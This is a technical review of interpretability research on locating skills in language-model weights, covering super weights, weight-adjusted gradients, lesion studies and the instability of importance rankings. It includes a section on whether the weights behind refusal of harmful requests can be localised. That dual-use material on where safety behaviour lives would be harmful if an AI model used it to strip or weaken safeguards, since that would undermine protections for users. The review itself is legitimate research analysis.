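The main experiment tested Llama 3.2 1B on five tasks, one of which was to work out which of two named people receives an object. The eight rival methods located important components by other means and then corrupted them with noise. Every method could change only ten components per task. In the table below, the rival is the one that reduced accuracy most on that task, and the general score is average accuracy on 24 other tasks. The original model had a perplexity of 11.1 and a general score of 50%.

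| Task | Accuracy drop in points (SCALPEL / rival) | Perplexity (SCALPEL / rival) | General score in % (SCALPEL / rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 / 18 | 11.2 / 12.3 | 49 / 45 |
| Common sense | 21 / 18 | 11.2 / 27.1 | 47 / 18 |
| Who receives the object | 43 / 38 | 11.2 / 104 | 49 / 4 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 / 25 | 11.1 / 16.6 | 50 / 38 |
| Analogies | 20 / 11 | 11.1 / 15.3 | 48 / 38 |

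The low side effects are impressive, but the comparison isn't quite fair as a test of localisation. SCALPEL trains its edit to spare other abilities, while noise is indiscriminate wherever it is applied. Training adapters on the components that the rival methods selected would separate the effect of the location from the effect of the edit. The differences in accuracy drop are also less reliable than they look, because each task had only 20 to 40 test examples and a lead of two or three points is about one example.

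*SCALPEL* reports that accuracy on common sense fell in six models with 1 to 9 billion weights, by between 10 points (Qwen3-4B) and 38 points (Ministral-8B), with little change in perplexity. Results were more uneven in a wider test of 24 abilities on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy on spatial reasoning rose slightly, and removing language generation raised perplexity from 11.1 to 50.6.

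In that test, accuracy on mathematics fell from 100% to 0%, which is suspiciously low. *SCALPEL* defines accuracy as the share of examples in which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that had lost the ability would score about 50%. A score of 0% would mean that the model almost always favours the wrong answer, and to do that it must still distinguish the two. The loss formula allows this, because the loss keeps falling after the correct answer's lead reaches zero. In one published example, the model had to complete "Diego gave the gift to" with either Estelle or Diego, and the correct name's lead in probability went from 0.312 to −0.224.

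### Does a large edit mark the place?

*SCALPEL* measures a layer's importance by the size of its edits, summing the Frobenius norm of BA (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) over the layer's matrices. Importance peaks in early layers for tasks about word forms, in middle to late layers for complex reasoning, and in still later layers for creative tasks. This order is plausible, and edits for related abilities resemble each other, so the sizes are probably not arbitrary.

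The weights found by optimisation could still be misleading, because the search favours places where a small edit removes the skill. Suppose an answer depends on a signal that passes through a weight of 10 in one layer and a weight of 1 in the next. Setting either weight to zero blocks the signal, but a search that penalises large edits will select the second layer, where the change is only 1 instead of 10. If the two weights were swapped, the signal would still be multiplied by 10 overall and the model would compute exactly the same thing, but the search would select the first layer. Edit size therefore depends partly on how a network happens to divide its scale between layers.

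The penalty on ordinary text similarly discourages edits to matrices where a change would disrupt the model's general use of language, even if the skill relies heavily on them.

*SCALPEL* also varied the rank of the edits and interprets the results as evidence that abilities occupy a few directions in weight space. On common sense, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 21 points, while ranks 4 and 8 lowered it by only 3. But a rank-8 adapter can represent every edit that a rank-2 adapter can, so training failed to find a suitable edit that was available to the larger adapters. One possible cause is the factor α/r, which shrinks the edit as the rank grows if α stays the same. The paper cautions that a rank-2 edit isn't necessarily the unique or minimal representation of an ability.

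### Is the search worth the extra work?

Grafting needs the most computing resources of these methods. It requires a full fine-tuning run, followed by 100 steps on batches of 1,024 examples, or about 100,000 example passes. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would also need 7 billion mask numbers on top of both versions of the model. SCALPEL uses fewer resources, with 20 passes over 160 to 320 training examples and very few trainable numbers, but it has to train new adapters for every ability.

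Scoring can come close to the results of optimisation with much less computation. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, calculated the Fisher information of every weight in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using one response from the model to each of 800 mathematics problems. They then trained only the highest-scoring weights with reinforcement learning. Training the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse. Panigrahi and colleagues had left open whether useful regions can be found without a fine-tuned model. This result partly answers that question, because the scores came from the model before training.

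But the experiments support different claims. Zhang and colleagues show that a set of weights can learn a skill. A successful graft shows that the changes fine-tuning made to a set of weights are enough to produce the skill when the other weights keep their pre-trained values. Bayazit and colleagues zero weights, which tests whether those weights are necessary for the skill. SCALPEL shows only that a skill can be removed. Its adapters add new values to the matrices, and these could block a skill that is still stored intact.

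None of these results shows that the region is the only one. The grafting search depends on its starting mask and on when it stops. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) argues that stopping early leaves the masks incompletely optimised, and repeats the search with an L1 constraint on the mask itself. The two versions performed about equally well on twelve language tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that the sparse set that supports learning need not be unique, and experiments on editing facts suggest the same. A scoring formula gives a single ranking for a given model and dataset, but only because scoring doesn't include a search for a second set of weights that would work as well.

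## Do the most important weights hold a skill or keep the whole model working?

Some high-scoring weights hold no particular skill, but the model can't write a sensible sentence without them. Many of the weights at the very top of a ranking seem to be of this kind, and in some language models, removing just one is enough to ruin all of the model's output.

### A single weight that LLaMA-7B cannot lose

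Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in LLaMA-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy was 69.2% and perplexity was 6.08. They named weights with such a large individual effect *super weights*. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six.

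Every super weight they found is in W_out, the second matrix of an MLP block, usually in an early layer. It works as follows:

1. One neuron in the block has an unusually high activation.
2. The super weight, which is also unusually large, multiplies this activation and adds the result to one coordinate of the token's vector. That coordinate becomes far larger than the others.
3. Later blocks only add to the vector, so the huge value stays in the same coordinate through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt.

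Zeroing the super weight in LLaMA-7B caused a failure that wasn't specific to any subject or task. It shrank the huge value by 75% and shifted the model's predictions towards punctuation and common words such as "the". For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Losing the huge value accounts for only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues restored it by hand while leaving the weight at zero, and report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven test scores in this condition match the intact model's to the hundredth of a point while the other five remain far below, which looks like a copying error.

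Finding a super weight takes one prompt and one forward pass, with no examples of any skill. Yu and colleagues look for a layer where both the inputs and the outputs of W_out contain an extreme value. The positions of the two values give the weight's coordinates in the matrix. They zero that weight and repeat the search until the extreme values are mostly gone.

A ranking for a skill could easily include these weights. Wanda should rank a super weight near the top for mathematics and for almost any other text, because the weight and its input are both unusually large. MathNeuro's subtraction would then exclude it from the mathematics region, but a ranking without that step would keep it.

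### Picking the largest weights doesn't find them

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test on ten models. They used published coordinates for five of the models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing.

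In the other five models, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Size was a poor guide, because the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83). *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) also states that super weights need not be the largest and that their importance depends on their coordinates.

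Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two groups of models also differ in how the researchers chose the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B may have a super weight that isn't among its two largest weights. Searching those five models for extreme activations would be a fairer test.

Some separate evidence suggests that models differ. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) checked 24 models for activations above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Some models had none. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) examined mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. All of them had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent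 text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Its three super weights were in the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as pivotal. Spreading the work over many experts may make a model less dependent on any one weight, but a handful of models is too few to establish that.

Wesel also found that some extreme activations appeared only with the prompt from the original code and disappeared when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages they tested. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for a version of that model, so a consistent spike doesn't by itself show that a weight is indispensable.

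### Does importance make a weight worth training?

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adjusting only the few weights a model depends on most is an efficient way to teach it something new. They trained those weights on 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy and kept every other weight frozen. The table gives their results for OLMo-1B, including a run with low-rank adapters like those in FILA.

| Trainable part | Trainable numbers | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
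|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top-ranked "super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top-ranked "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the W_out matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank adapters on the W_out matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the top-ranked weights reduced the model to guessing, while training an equal number of random weights in the same type of matrix improved it. OLMo-7B, which started at 73.3%, also fell to about 26%. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight's importance differs from its trainability in isolation. A model may need a weight to function, yet changing that weight alone may be a bad way to teach the model anything.

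Subramanian and colleagues argue that an adapter changes a whole layer in a coordinated way, while changing scattered weights disturbs their relationship with the frozen weights around them. But training weights at random positions worked, even though those were scattered too. So they also propose that a super weight's large activation produces a large gradient, which leads to a large update and an even larger disturbance.

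The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, could explain the result more simply. All the runs reported in the paper used AdamW with a rate of 0.0001. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the same amount per step, so if a weight's input is 1,000 times larger than usual, a step changes the layer's output 1,000 times as much. A rate that suits random weights could therefore be far too high for super weights.

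Some of the results fit this explanation. The trained super weights in OLMo-1B changed by 8.19% on average and by up to 30.89%. In the run with 36,864 trainable weights, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, which often happens when the steps are too large. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some increase slightly improved accuracy, so these weights can change somewhat without lowering accuracy. Repeating the training with rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times lower would show whether training the top-ranked weights is ineffective or just requires smaller steps.

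The paper's own measurements only weakly support its theory, which predicts that the loss should curve much more sharply around super weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median candidate had only 0.86 times the curvature of a random weight. A few extreme ratios, one as high as 74.5, raised the mean to 2.48. Most of the candidates may not have been super weights, since the researchers took the top three from every layer.

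It is also unclear which weights the training experiments used. According to the methods section, the researchers chose them by size, but according to the limitations section, they used the coordinates Yu and colleagues found from extreme activations. Only two super weights have been published for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 weights must have been something else. The comparison with random positions was run only once, on the smaller model, so repeating it would also be useful.

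Importance and trainability are still worth distinguishing, but important weights don't always train badly. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the weights with the highest Fisher scores, the model learned mathematics well, although that set of weights was much larger and the training used reinforcement learning.

### Weight-adjusted gradients find another fragile set

Super weights turn up without any task data. One might expect a score calculated on a particular task to find more specialised weights. Datta and colleagues use the weight-adjusted gradient, or WAG:

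WAG_i = −w_i g_i

This is first-order saliency with its sign kept, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a proportional change in a weight. If a weight grows by a small fraction ε, the loss changes by about −ε × WAG_i. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.3 has a WAG of −0.6, so increasing the weight by 1% should raise the loss by about 0.006.

Datta and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on programming, GSM8K mathematics and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They scored the weights in the attention and MLP blocks for each task, ranked them across the whole model and zeroed those at the extremes of the ranking. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance on most of the tasks close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient or by size alone didn't consistently cause a collapse.

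The sign of a weight's score was a poor predictor of how removing the weight would change the loss. Zeroing a weight corresponds to ε = −1, so the formula predicts that the loss will change by WAG_i. Removing the weights with the most negative scores should therefore lower the loss, but it also made the models collapse. Zeroing thousands of weights is too large a change for a first-order formula. A large WAG score, positive or negative, seems to indicate only that the model is sensitive to that weight.

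The collapsed models' answers suggest general damage. After Qwen3-4B lost 8,000 weights that Datta and colleagues had selected for mathematics, it was asked how much money Greg and his three siblings would each get from $20, and it repeated "Greg" over and over. In the programming test, after losing 4,000 weights, it repeated fragments of the function's description and never wrote the function. We can learn little about mathematics or programming from these failures, because a model that keeps repeating itself will fail at anything that requires a written answer.

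One example looks more like damage to reasoning. When the researchers removed the 8,000 lowest-scoring weights, Qwen3-4B answered the same question fluently but divided the money by three, leaving out Greg. We can't tell from a single answer whether this was a specific loss of mathematical ability or an early stage of a more general decline.

The selected weights were mostly in the last layers, whatever the task. This is consistent with their removal damaging the whole model, since the last layers help determine every word it produces. But different tasks could also depend on different weights within those layers. Removing the weights for one task and testing the model on another would have distinguished these possibilities, but Datta and colleagues report no such experiment.

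The concentration in the last layers also depends on looking only at the most extreme scores. Average absolute scores were highest in early to middle layers, and the exact depth varied with the task. MathNeuro shortlists the same share of weights in every layer, and the weights it identified were spread evenly across layers. Where a skill appears to be located can therefore depend on how researchers summarise the scores.

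A ranking can be useful for compression even if none of its top weights belongs to a particular skill, because important weights are worth protecting whether they are general or specialised. Datta and colleagues stored most of LLaMA3.2-3B with 4 bits per weight and kept selected groups of weights at 16 bits. The average score on programming tests was 35.2% when they chose the groups with the highest absolute WAG, 34.8% when they used an Optimal Brain Surgeon score and 29.2% when they chose groups at random. The choice mattered much less in Gemma3-12B, where the scores were 53.3%, 52.4% and 52.3% in the same order.

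### Shared weights and weights for one language

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* looks for both kinds of weight in the same models. The study covers six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on Chinese, English and French books and calculated each weight's importance for each language:

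importance for a language = |w_i| × Σ_t |g_i(t)|

The sum is taken over the absolute gradients from all the training steps. A weight's *core* score is its total importance for the three languages. Its *specific* score for French is its percentile in the French ranking minus the higher of its percentiles in the other two rankings. A weight at the 99th percentile in every language gets a specific score of zero, while one at the 70th percentile for French and the 20th for the others scores 0.5. A "French-specific" weight therefore ranks higher for French than for the other two languages, but it may not be among the most important weights for French.

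The researchers then made a "lesion" for each score by zeroing the 1% of weights that ranked highest on it in every layer and type of matrix. The core lesion raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to 3,792,673. Giving every token in Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 the same probability would produce a perplexity of only about 150,000, so the damaged model did much worse than uniform guessing.

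The researchers wanted to find out which weights help a language model predict brain activity. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language, and fitted a linear model that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the language model's final-layer vectors. The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60.32% on average. It also made properties such as sentence length and grammatical structure harder to read from the language model's vectors.

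As a control, the researchers zeroed random weights and compared the results with those of the core lesion. They argue that this control and the concentration of the losses in the brain's language areas make general damage less plausible as the only explanation. But they acknowledge that it could still be part of the explanation, since a model that can hardly process language may predict the brain badly for many reasons. Zeroing random weights controls for how many weights are removed, but not for how badly the model works without them. The researchers suggest varying the size of the lesion and comparing models whose language performance has fallen by the same amount.

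The language-specific lesions are more informative about specialisation. They had smaller effects and left the vectors for the three languages clearly separated. In the 8-billion-weight Mistral model, each lesion reduced the accuracy of brain predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. Lesions for English or French also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than predictions for Chinese speakers. Every lesion removed the same share of weights, so the number removed can't explain this pattern. It suggests that the selected weights are partly specialised, with more overlap between related languages.

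### How to tell a lost skill from a broken model

Before calling a weight specific to a skill, researchers need to remove it and measure the model's unrelated abilities and whether it still writes fluent text. Multiple-choice tests of unrelated abilities can miss severe damage, because a model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others, even if all four probabilities are tiny. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, although its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold. Wesel saw the same thing in Qwen3-MoE. Without its super weights, the model still scored above the guessing rate on MMLU but produced strings of asterisks when asked what to order at a restaurant.

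Tests that require written answers can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that can only repeat "Greg" gets zero on GSM8K, even if it could still pick the right answer from a list. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text and reading some of the model's answers would reveal this failure.

Removing random weights is a useful but weak control, since removing a few thousand usually has little effect on a model. A stricter control for 1,500 "mathematics" weights would be 1,500 "programming" weights chosen by the same scoring method. Researchers would remove each set separately and test the model on both tasks. If each removal ruins performance on both, the ranking has probably found weights that keep the whole model working.

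## Do the rankings stay the same when the data, the seed or the score changes?

If particular weights store a skill, a good method should find roughly the same weights from any reasonable set of examples. Most studies compute scores on only one dataset before intervening, so it's unclear whether another dataset would have led to a different region.

### Ten datasets, ten regions

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran this check on four published methods for locating safety behaviour (here, mainly refusing harmful requests). They gave each method ten identification datasets, one from the method's original paper and nine they sampled from a public collection of harmful questions. For each method, they calculated the IoU of the ten resulting regions, which is the number of weights found in all ten divided by the number found in at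 least one.

They also removed from every region the weights that ranked highly on ordinary, harmless requests, much as MathNeuro removes the weights on its general shortlist, and repeated the calculation. The models had 7 to 13 billion weights. The ranges below cover several models and, for SNIP (first-order saliency) and Wanda, several region sizes.

| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten regions | IoU without weights for ordinary tasks |
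|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights of a low-rank adapter | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

NLSR's overlap of 0.01 comes from Mistral 7B. Its overlap was 0.39 on Llama 3 8B and 0.45 on Qwen2.5 7B. Unlike the other methods, NLSR looks for the region inside an adapter trained for the purpose. Many different pairs of matrices B and A have the same product BA, so two training runs could make the same change to the model with different entries in B and A. That might lower the overlap, but it doesn't explain why the overlap almost vanished in only one of the three models.

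The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects a block of consecutive layers in two stages. The first stage compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions and finds the layers where they begin to separate. This worked equally well with all ten datasets, so the rough location was repeatable. The second stage narrows the range by counting how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions. Li and colleagues could not reproduce this stage. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, and their own counts did not match the published ones. Different sets of harmless questions also gave different boundaries. In Llama 3 8B, the candidates for the last layer of the block were 13, 16 and 28.

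### What an overlap of 0.29 means

Li and colleagues say that the IoU should ideally be exactly 1, which is too strict because any score computed from 128 examples contains some sampling noise. They don't give a chance level, but it is easy to calculate. Two random regions that each contain 1% of the weights share 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all weights and together cover 0.0199, which gives an IoU of about 0.005. For ten random regions of that size, the IoU is practically zero. Even the lower SNIP values are therefore far above chance.

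It is tempting to read an IoU of 0.29 as "the regions share 29% of their weights", but that is wrong for ten regions. A further calculation, also not in the paper, gives the possible range. Let every region have size 1, and let *c* be the part that all ten have in common. The size of the union depends on where the remaining weights fall:

- If each remaining weight is in only one region, the union is c + 10(1 − c). Setting c divided by this union to 0.29 gives c ≈ 0.80.
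- If each remaining weight is in nine of the ten regions, the union is c + 10(1 − c)/9. The same equation gives c ≈ 0.31.

With an IoU of 0.29, the weights shared by all ten regions could therefore make up anywhere from about 31% to about 80% of each region. The selection is clearly unstable, since at least a fifth of the weights in each region are missing from at least one of the other nine. But the regions may still have most of their weights in common.

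In Llama 2 7B, the IoU for the top 1% of SNIP weights fell from 0.29 to 0.18 when Li and colleagues filtered out the weights that ranked in the top 2% for ordinary requests. Filtering lowers the IoU only if it removes a larger share of the weights found in all ten regions than of the weights found in at least one, so the shared weights were more likely than the others to matter for ordinary tasks too. Much of the agreement between unfiltered regions therefore seems to come from weights that the model needs for general purposes, and the regions agree less on the weights specific to safety.

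### How much the choice of examples matters

Adding regions to a group can never raise its IoU, so a researcher might look for the point at which the IoU stops falling. Li and colleagues tried this with SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B. When they added one of the nine sampled datasets last, the filtered IoU fell by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When they reversed the order and added the original paper's dataset last, it fell by 23.7%. The IoU had appeared to converge because the nine sampled datasets were almost identical in average meaning, according to a text-embedding model, while the original one was slightly different.

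They also built datasets that each covered a single category of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, and checked whether similar categories led to similar regions. The correlation between similarity of meaning and filtered overlap was between 0.51 and 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron. The SNIP and Wanda figures are based on just five categories, which make ten pairs. Each category appears in four of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance is probably overstated.

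The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) looks for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. It reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. Pooling several templates could therefore produce a region that doesn't reflect how the model handles any one of them.

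*Follow the Features* (2026) is a counterexample, though it ranked features rather than single weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of learned patterns, called features. The paper ranked about 65,000 features by their importance for following instructions, once on each of two datasets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 and the same top ten features, but agreement was lower in longer lists. Agreement should be easier to get for a behaviour as general as instruction-following than for a narrow skill, but the result suggests that feature rankings may be more repeatable than weight rankings.

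### Why Wanda looks steadier than SNIP

Changing the dataset changes the input norms in a Wanda score but not the weight sizes. If the norms change only slightly, only weights already close to the cut-off can enter or leave the region. The gradients in first-order saliency can change greatly from one set of examples to the next.

This kind of stability is not evidence that the ranking is right. Ranking weights by size alone would give an IoU of 1 for any ten datasets, because it doesn't use the data.

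In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs (2026) tested whether steady rankings are also accurate. They scored whole rows of the weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, once with 8 passages of Wikipedia text and once with 128 passages that included the same 8. They then zeroed the 30% of rows that ranked lowest with 128 passages. This should do little damage if a score identifies rows the model can do without. Two of the scores they used were layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the components, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the actual input.

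| Score | IoU of the selected rows, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, added up over each row | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.64 | 830 |

The intact model had a perplexity of 10.6, and zeroing random rows raised it to about 762,000. Removing the rows ranked as unimportant by the two most repeatable scores severely damaged the model, while using the less repeatable scores did far less damage.

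This experiment shows that a ranking can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be very poor. It is not a fair test of Wanda as a pruning method, though, because Eswar and colleagues ranked rows from all layers together instead of comparing weights that feed the same output.

### The 95% agreement within one dataset

Christ and colleagues found that MathNeuro selected about 95% of the same weights from two samples of the same datasets. This seems to contradict the results above, because MathNeuro also uses Wanda scores. The conflict is partly due to how overlap is measured, since the 95% is for two regions and the IoU above is for ten. If every pair among ten equal-sized regions shared 95% of its weights, the IoU of all ten could still be anywhere between about 0.52 and 0.83. Wanda's unfiltered values of 0.55 to 0.72 fall inside that range.

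But MathNeuro's region is filtered, so the closer comparison is with Wanda's filtered values of 0.25 to 0.37. Counting alone can't explain values that low. Neither can sample size, since both studies used 100 or more examples. One of the ten safety datasets came from a different source, which would lower the overlap. The models, the behaviour and the thresholds also differed, and nobody seems to have varied these one at a time. For now, the 95% is best taken as applying only to resampling one pair of datasets in one model. It doesn't predict which weights would be selected using a different collection of mathematics problems.

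### Moving the cut-off

For SNIP and Wanda, larger regions overlapped more. In Llama 2 7B, the IoU rose from 0.29 to 0.42 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.72 for Wanda as the region grew from 1% to 9% of each matrix. A likely reason is that borderline weights make up a smaller share of a larger region. Chance can't explain the rise, because ten random regions of 9% would still have an IoU close to zero.

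Agreement between two rankings can also fall as the list gets longer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons in Pythia-1B with two versions of a gradient score. One counted only a neuron's direct effect, and the other also counted its effects through later MLP blocks. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. A smaller change, to how the score measured a neuron's activation, left the top 50 in the same order and kept 944 of the top 1,024. Two scores can therefore agree on the top few neurons and disagree about most of the rest, which matters because published regions often contain thousands or millions of weights.

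### Different scores on the same model

Changing the score can change the region, even with the same model and examples. Eswar and colleagues compared the complete rankings of rows in Llama 3.1 8B using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Magnitude, Wanda and average activation agreed fairly well with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88. Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and a combination of the two also agreed fairly well, at 0.65 to 0.91, although including the combination inflates these figures. Correlations between the two groups were negative, from −0.30 to −0.58. In Qwen3 8B they ranged from −0.43 to 0.04.

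This opposition is probably due in part to differences between layers. Magnitude and Wanda tended to rank rows in late layers higher, while the gradient-based and relevance-based scores tended to rank rows in early and middle layers higher. Because the ranking pooled all the layers, this difference would produce a negative correlation even if the scores ranked the rows within each layer the same way.

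Agreement was much worse when the researchers scored rows for their part in a specific behaviour, refusing harmful requests. The top 1% of rows according to integrated gradients and the top 1% according to layer-wise relevance propagation had an IoU of 0.03 to 0.06 in all four models they tested, which means each list shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. A random list had an IoU of about 0.005, as expected for two random 1% lists. Eswar and colleagues infer that many different sets of rows can be sufficient for the behaviour, so a top-ranked set should not be read as its only mechanism.

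Changing the settings of a single method can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied one circuit-finding method on an instruction-tuned Llama model by replacing the sum over examples with a median and changing how the method disrupts activations. On a task that requires a number greater than a given one, the overlap with the reference circuit dropped to 0.086. On the task of working out which of two people receives an object, two variants had an overlap of 0.071. The paper concludes that the variants isolate different artefacts of noisy data instead of converging on one circuit.

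Methods built on different principles therefore agree far less than the Fisher-related scores that Benzing compared.

### Seeds for scoring and seeds for training

Some scoring procedures make random choices, which are determined by a starting number called a seed. The mildest test of whether their rankings are stable is to repeat the scoring on the same model with a different seed. *ShapLoRA* (2026) scores the components of a low-rank adapter by randomly masking them. Three runs with different seeds gave rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, so the random masking added little noise.

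Training the model again is a much harder test. Lanyon and colleagues ran Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) ten times on each of their 75 separately trained networks. If a researcher trains *I* networks and repeats the unlearning *J* times on each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

Here σ²_train is the variance between networks and σ²_unlearn is the variance between repeated runs on the same network. More runs per network shrink only the second term, so studies that repeat the unlearning ten times on one network can't detect the variation between networks.

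SSD should give the same result every time on a given network, but the published code did not. It averaged the gradients of each batch before squaring them, the shortcut that van de Ven found in other libraries, so the importance scores depended on which images were in the same batch. When the task was to forget a whole class, reshuffling the images changed the scores enough to produce an average variance in retained accuracy of 40.4, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

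The corrected code removed this source of variation, but the differences between networks remained. Given the average variances, a researcher would need about 1,400 trained networks to estimate the mean retained accuracy with a 95% confidence interval one point wide, and about 7,000 for accuracy on the forgotten class. Networks retrained without the forgotten class varied much less, so the variation probably came from how the original networks responded to SSD rather than from large differences in their ability.

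Lanyon and colleagues also trained five versions of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Some unlearning methods gave results across nearly the whole possible range. One of these, gradient ascent, doesn't rank weights at all, so sensitivity to the training seed isn't unique to importance scores.

These experiments measured the outcome of unlearning, not which weights the method selected. Direct comparisons of rankings across retrained networks seem to be rare. They are also technically difficult, because two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with all their weights, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points could therefore use the same mechanism and still have regions that overlap no more than they would by chance. A meaningful comparison would have to match up the neurons first, or use several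 fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model, in which the neurons' positions still largely correspond.

### No stable region, or no method that finds it?

Li and colleagues leave two explanations open. Safety behaviour may be spread over the network and depend on the input, so that each dataset reveals a different part of it. Other weights may also take over the same function when some are unavailable. If so, there is no fixed region to find, and we should expect distinct circuits for different prompt templates. The low overlap between equally good sets of rows also fits, because a redundant skill has no unique location.

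The other explanation is that a region exists but the scores are too noisy to identify it. Changing a circuit-finding method's settings changes the result even when the model and task stay the same, so at least that part of the instability comes from the method. Better estimates can help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a revised method and compares it with an established one. When the researchers resampled the data, the revised method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the established method's, and they were about as faithful to the model's behaviour. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each neuron by its average contribution over many examples minus a penalty for uncertainty, so that a few unusual examples can't push a neuron to the top. This favours neurons that contribute consistently within one dataset, but they may not rank as highly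 in another.

Li and colleagues point out that a region could also exist without a sharp boundary. If importance declines gradually, any cut-off will separate weights with nearly equal scores, and a little noise will move many of them across it.

The SafeNeuron result for Llama 3 8B gives some idea of how much of the disagreement comes from the method itself. If adding the original dataset last lowered the filtered IoU by 23.7%, to 0.19 for all ten datasets, the other nine, which were nearly identical, must have had an IoU of only about 0.25 among themselves. Most of the disagreement was therefore there before the subject matter changed, which points to noisy scores or a blurred boundary more than to a different safety mechanism for each dataset. Researchers could run the same comparison for any skill by measuring the overlap between repeated samples of one dataset, then checking how much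 further it falls when they switch to another.

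## How can a claimed location be checked against the truth?

The row-removal test by Eswar and colleagues showed that a ranking can be repeatable and still wrong. Measuring a ranking's accuracy requires knowing which weights the skill depends on. Nobody knows this in advance for an ordinary model, because training adjusts all the weights together.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call it circular to use the region found by a more trusted method as the answer key, because this only measures whether the two methods agree. Scores related to Fisher information, for instance, agree largely because they calculate nearly the same thing.

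### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made an answer key of their own. They collected 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used four language models trained on older text. They repeated the following steps for each sentence:

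1. Pick 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the MLP blocks at random.
2. Train only the outgoing weights of those neurons (their rows of W_out) until the model has memorised the sentence. Every other weight stays frozen.
3. Run a localisation method on the altered model and let it select a fixed share of the neurons in each layer.
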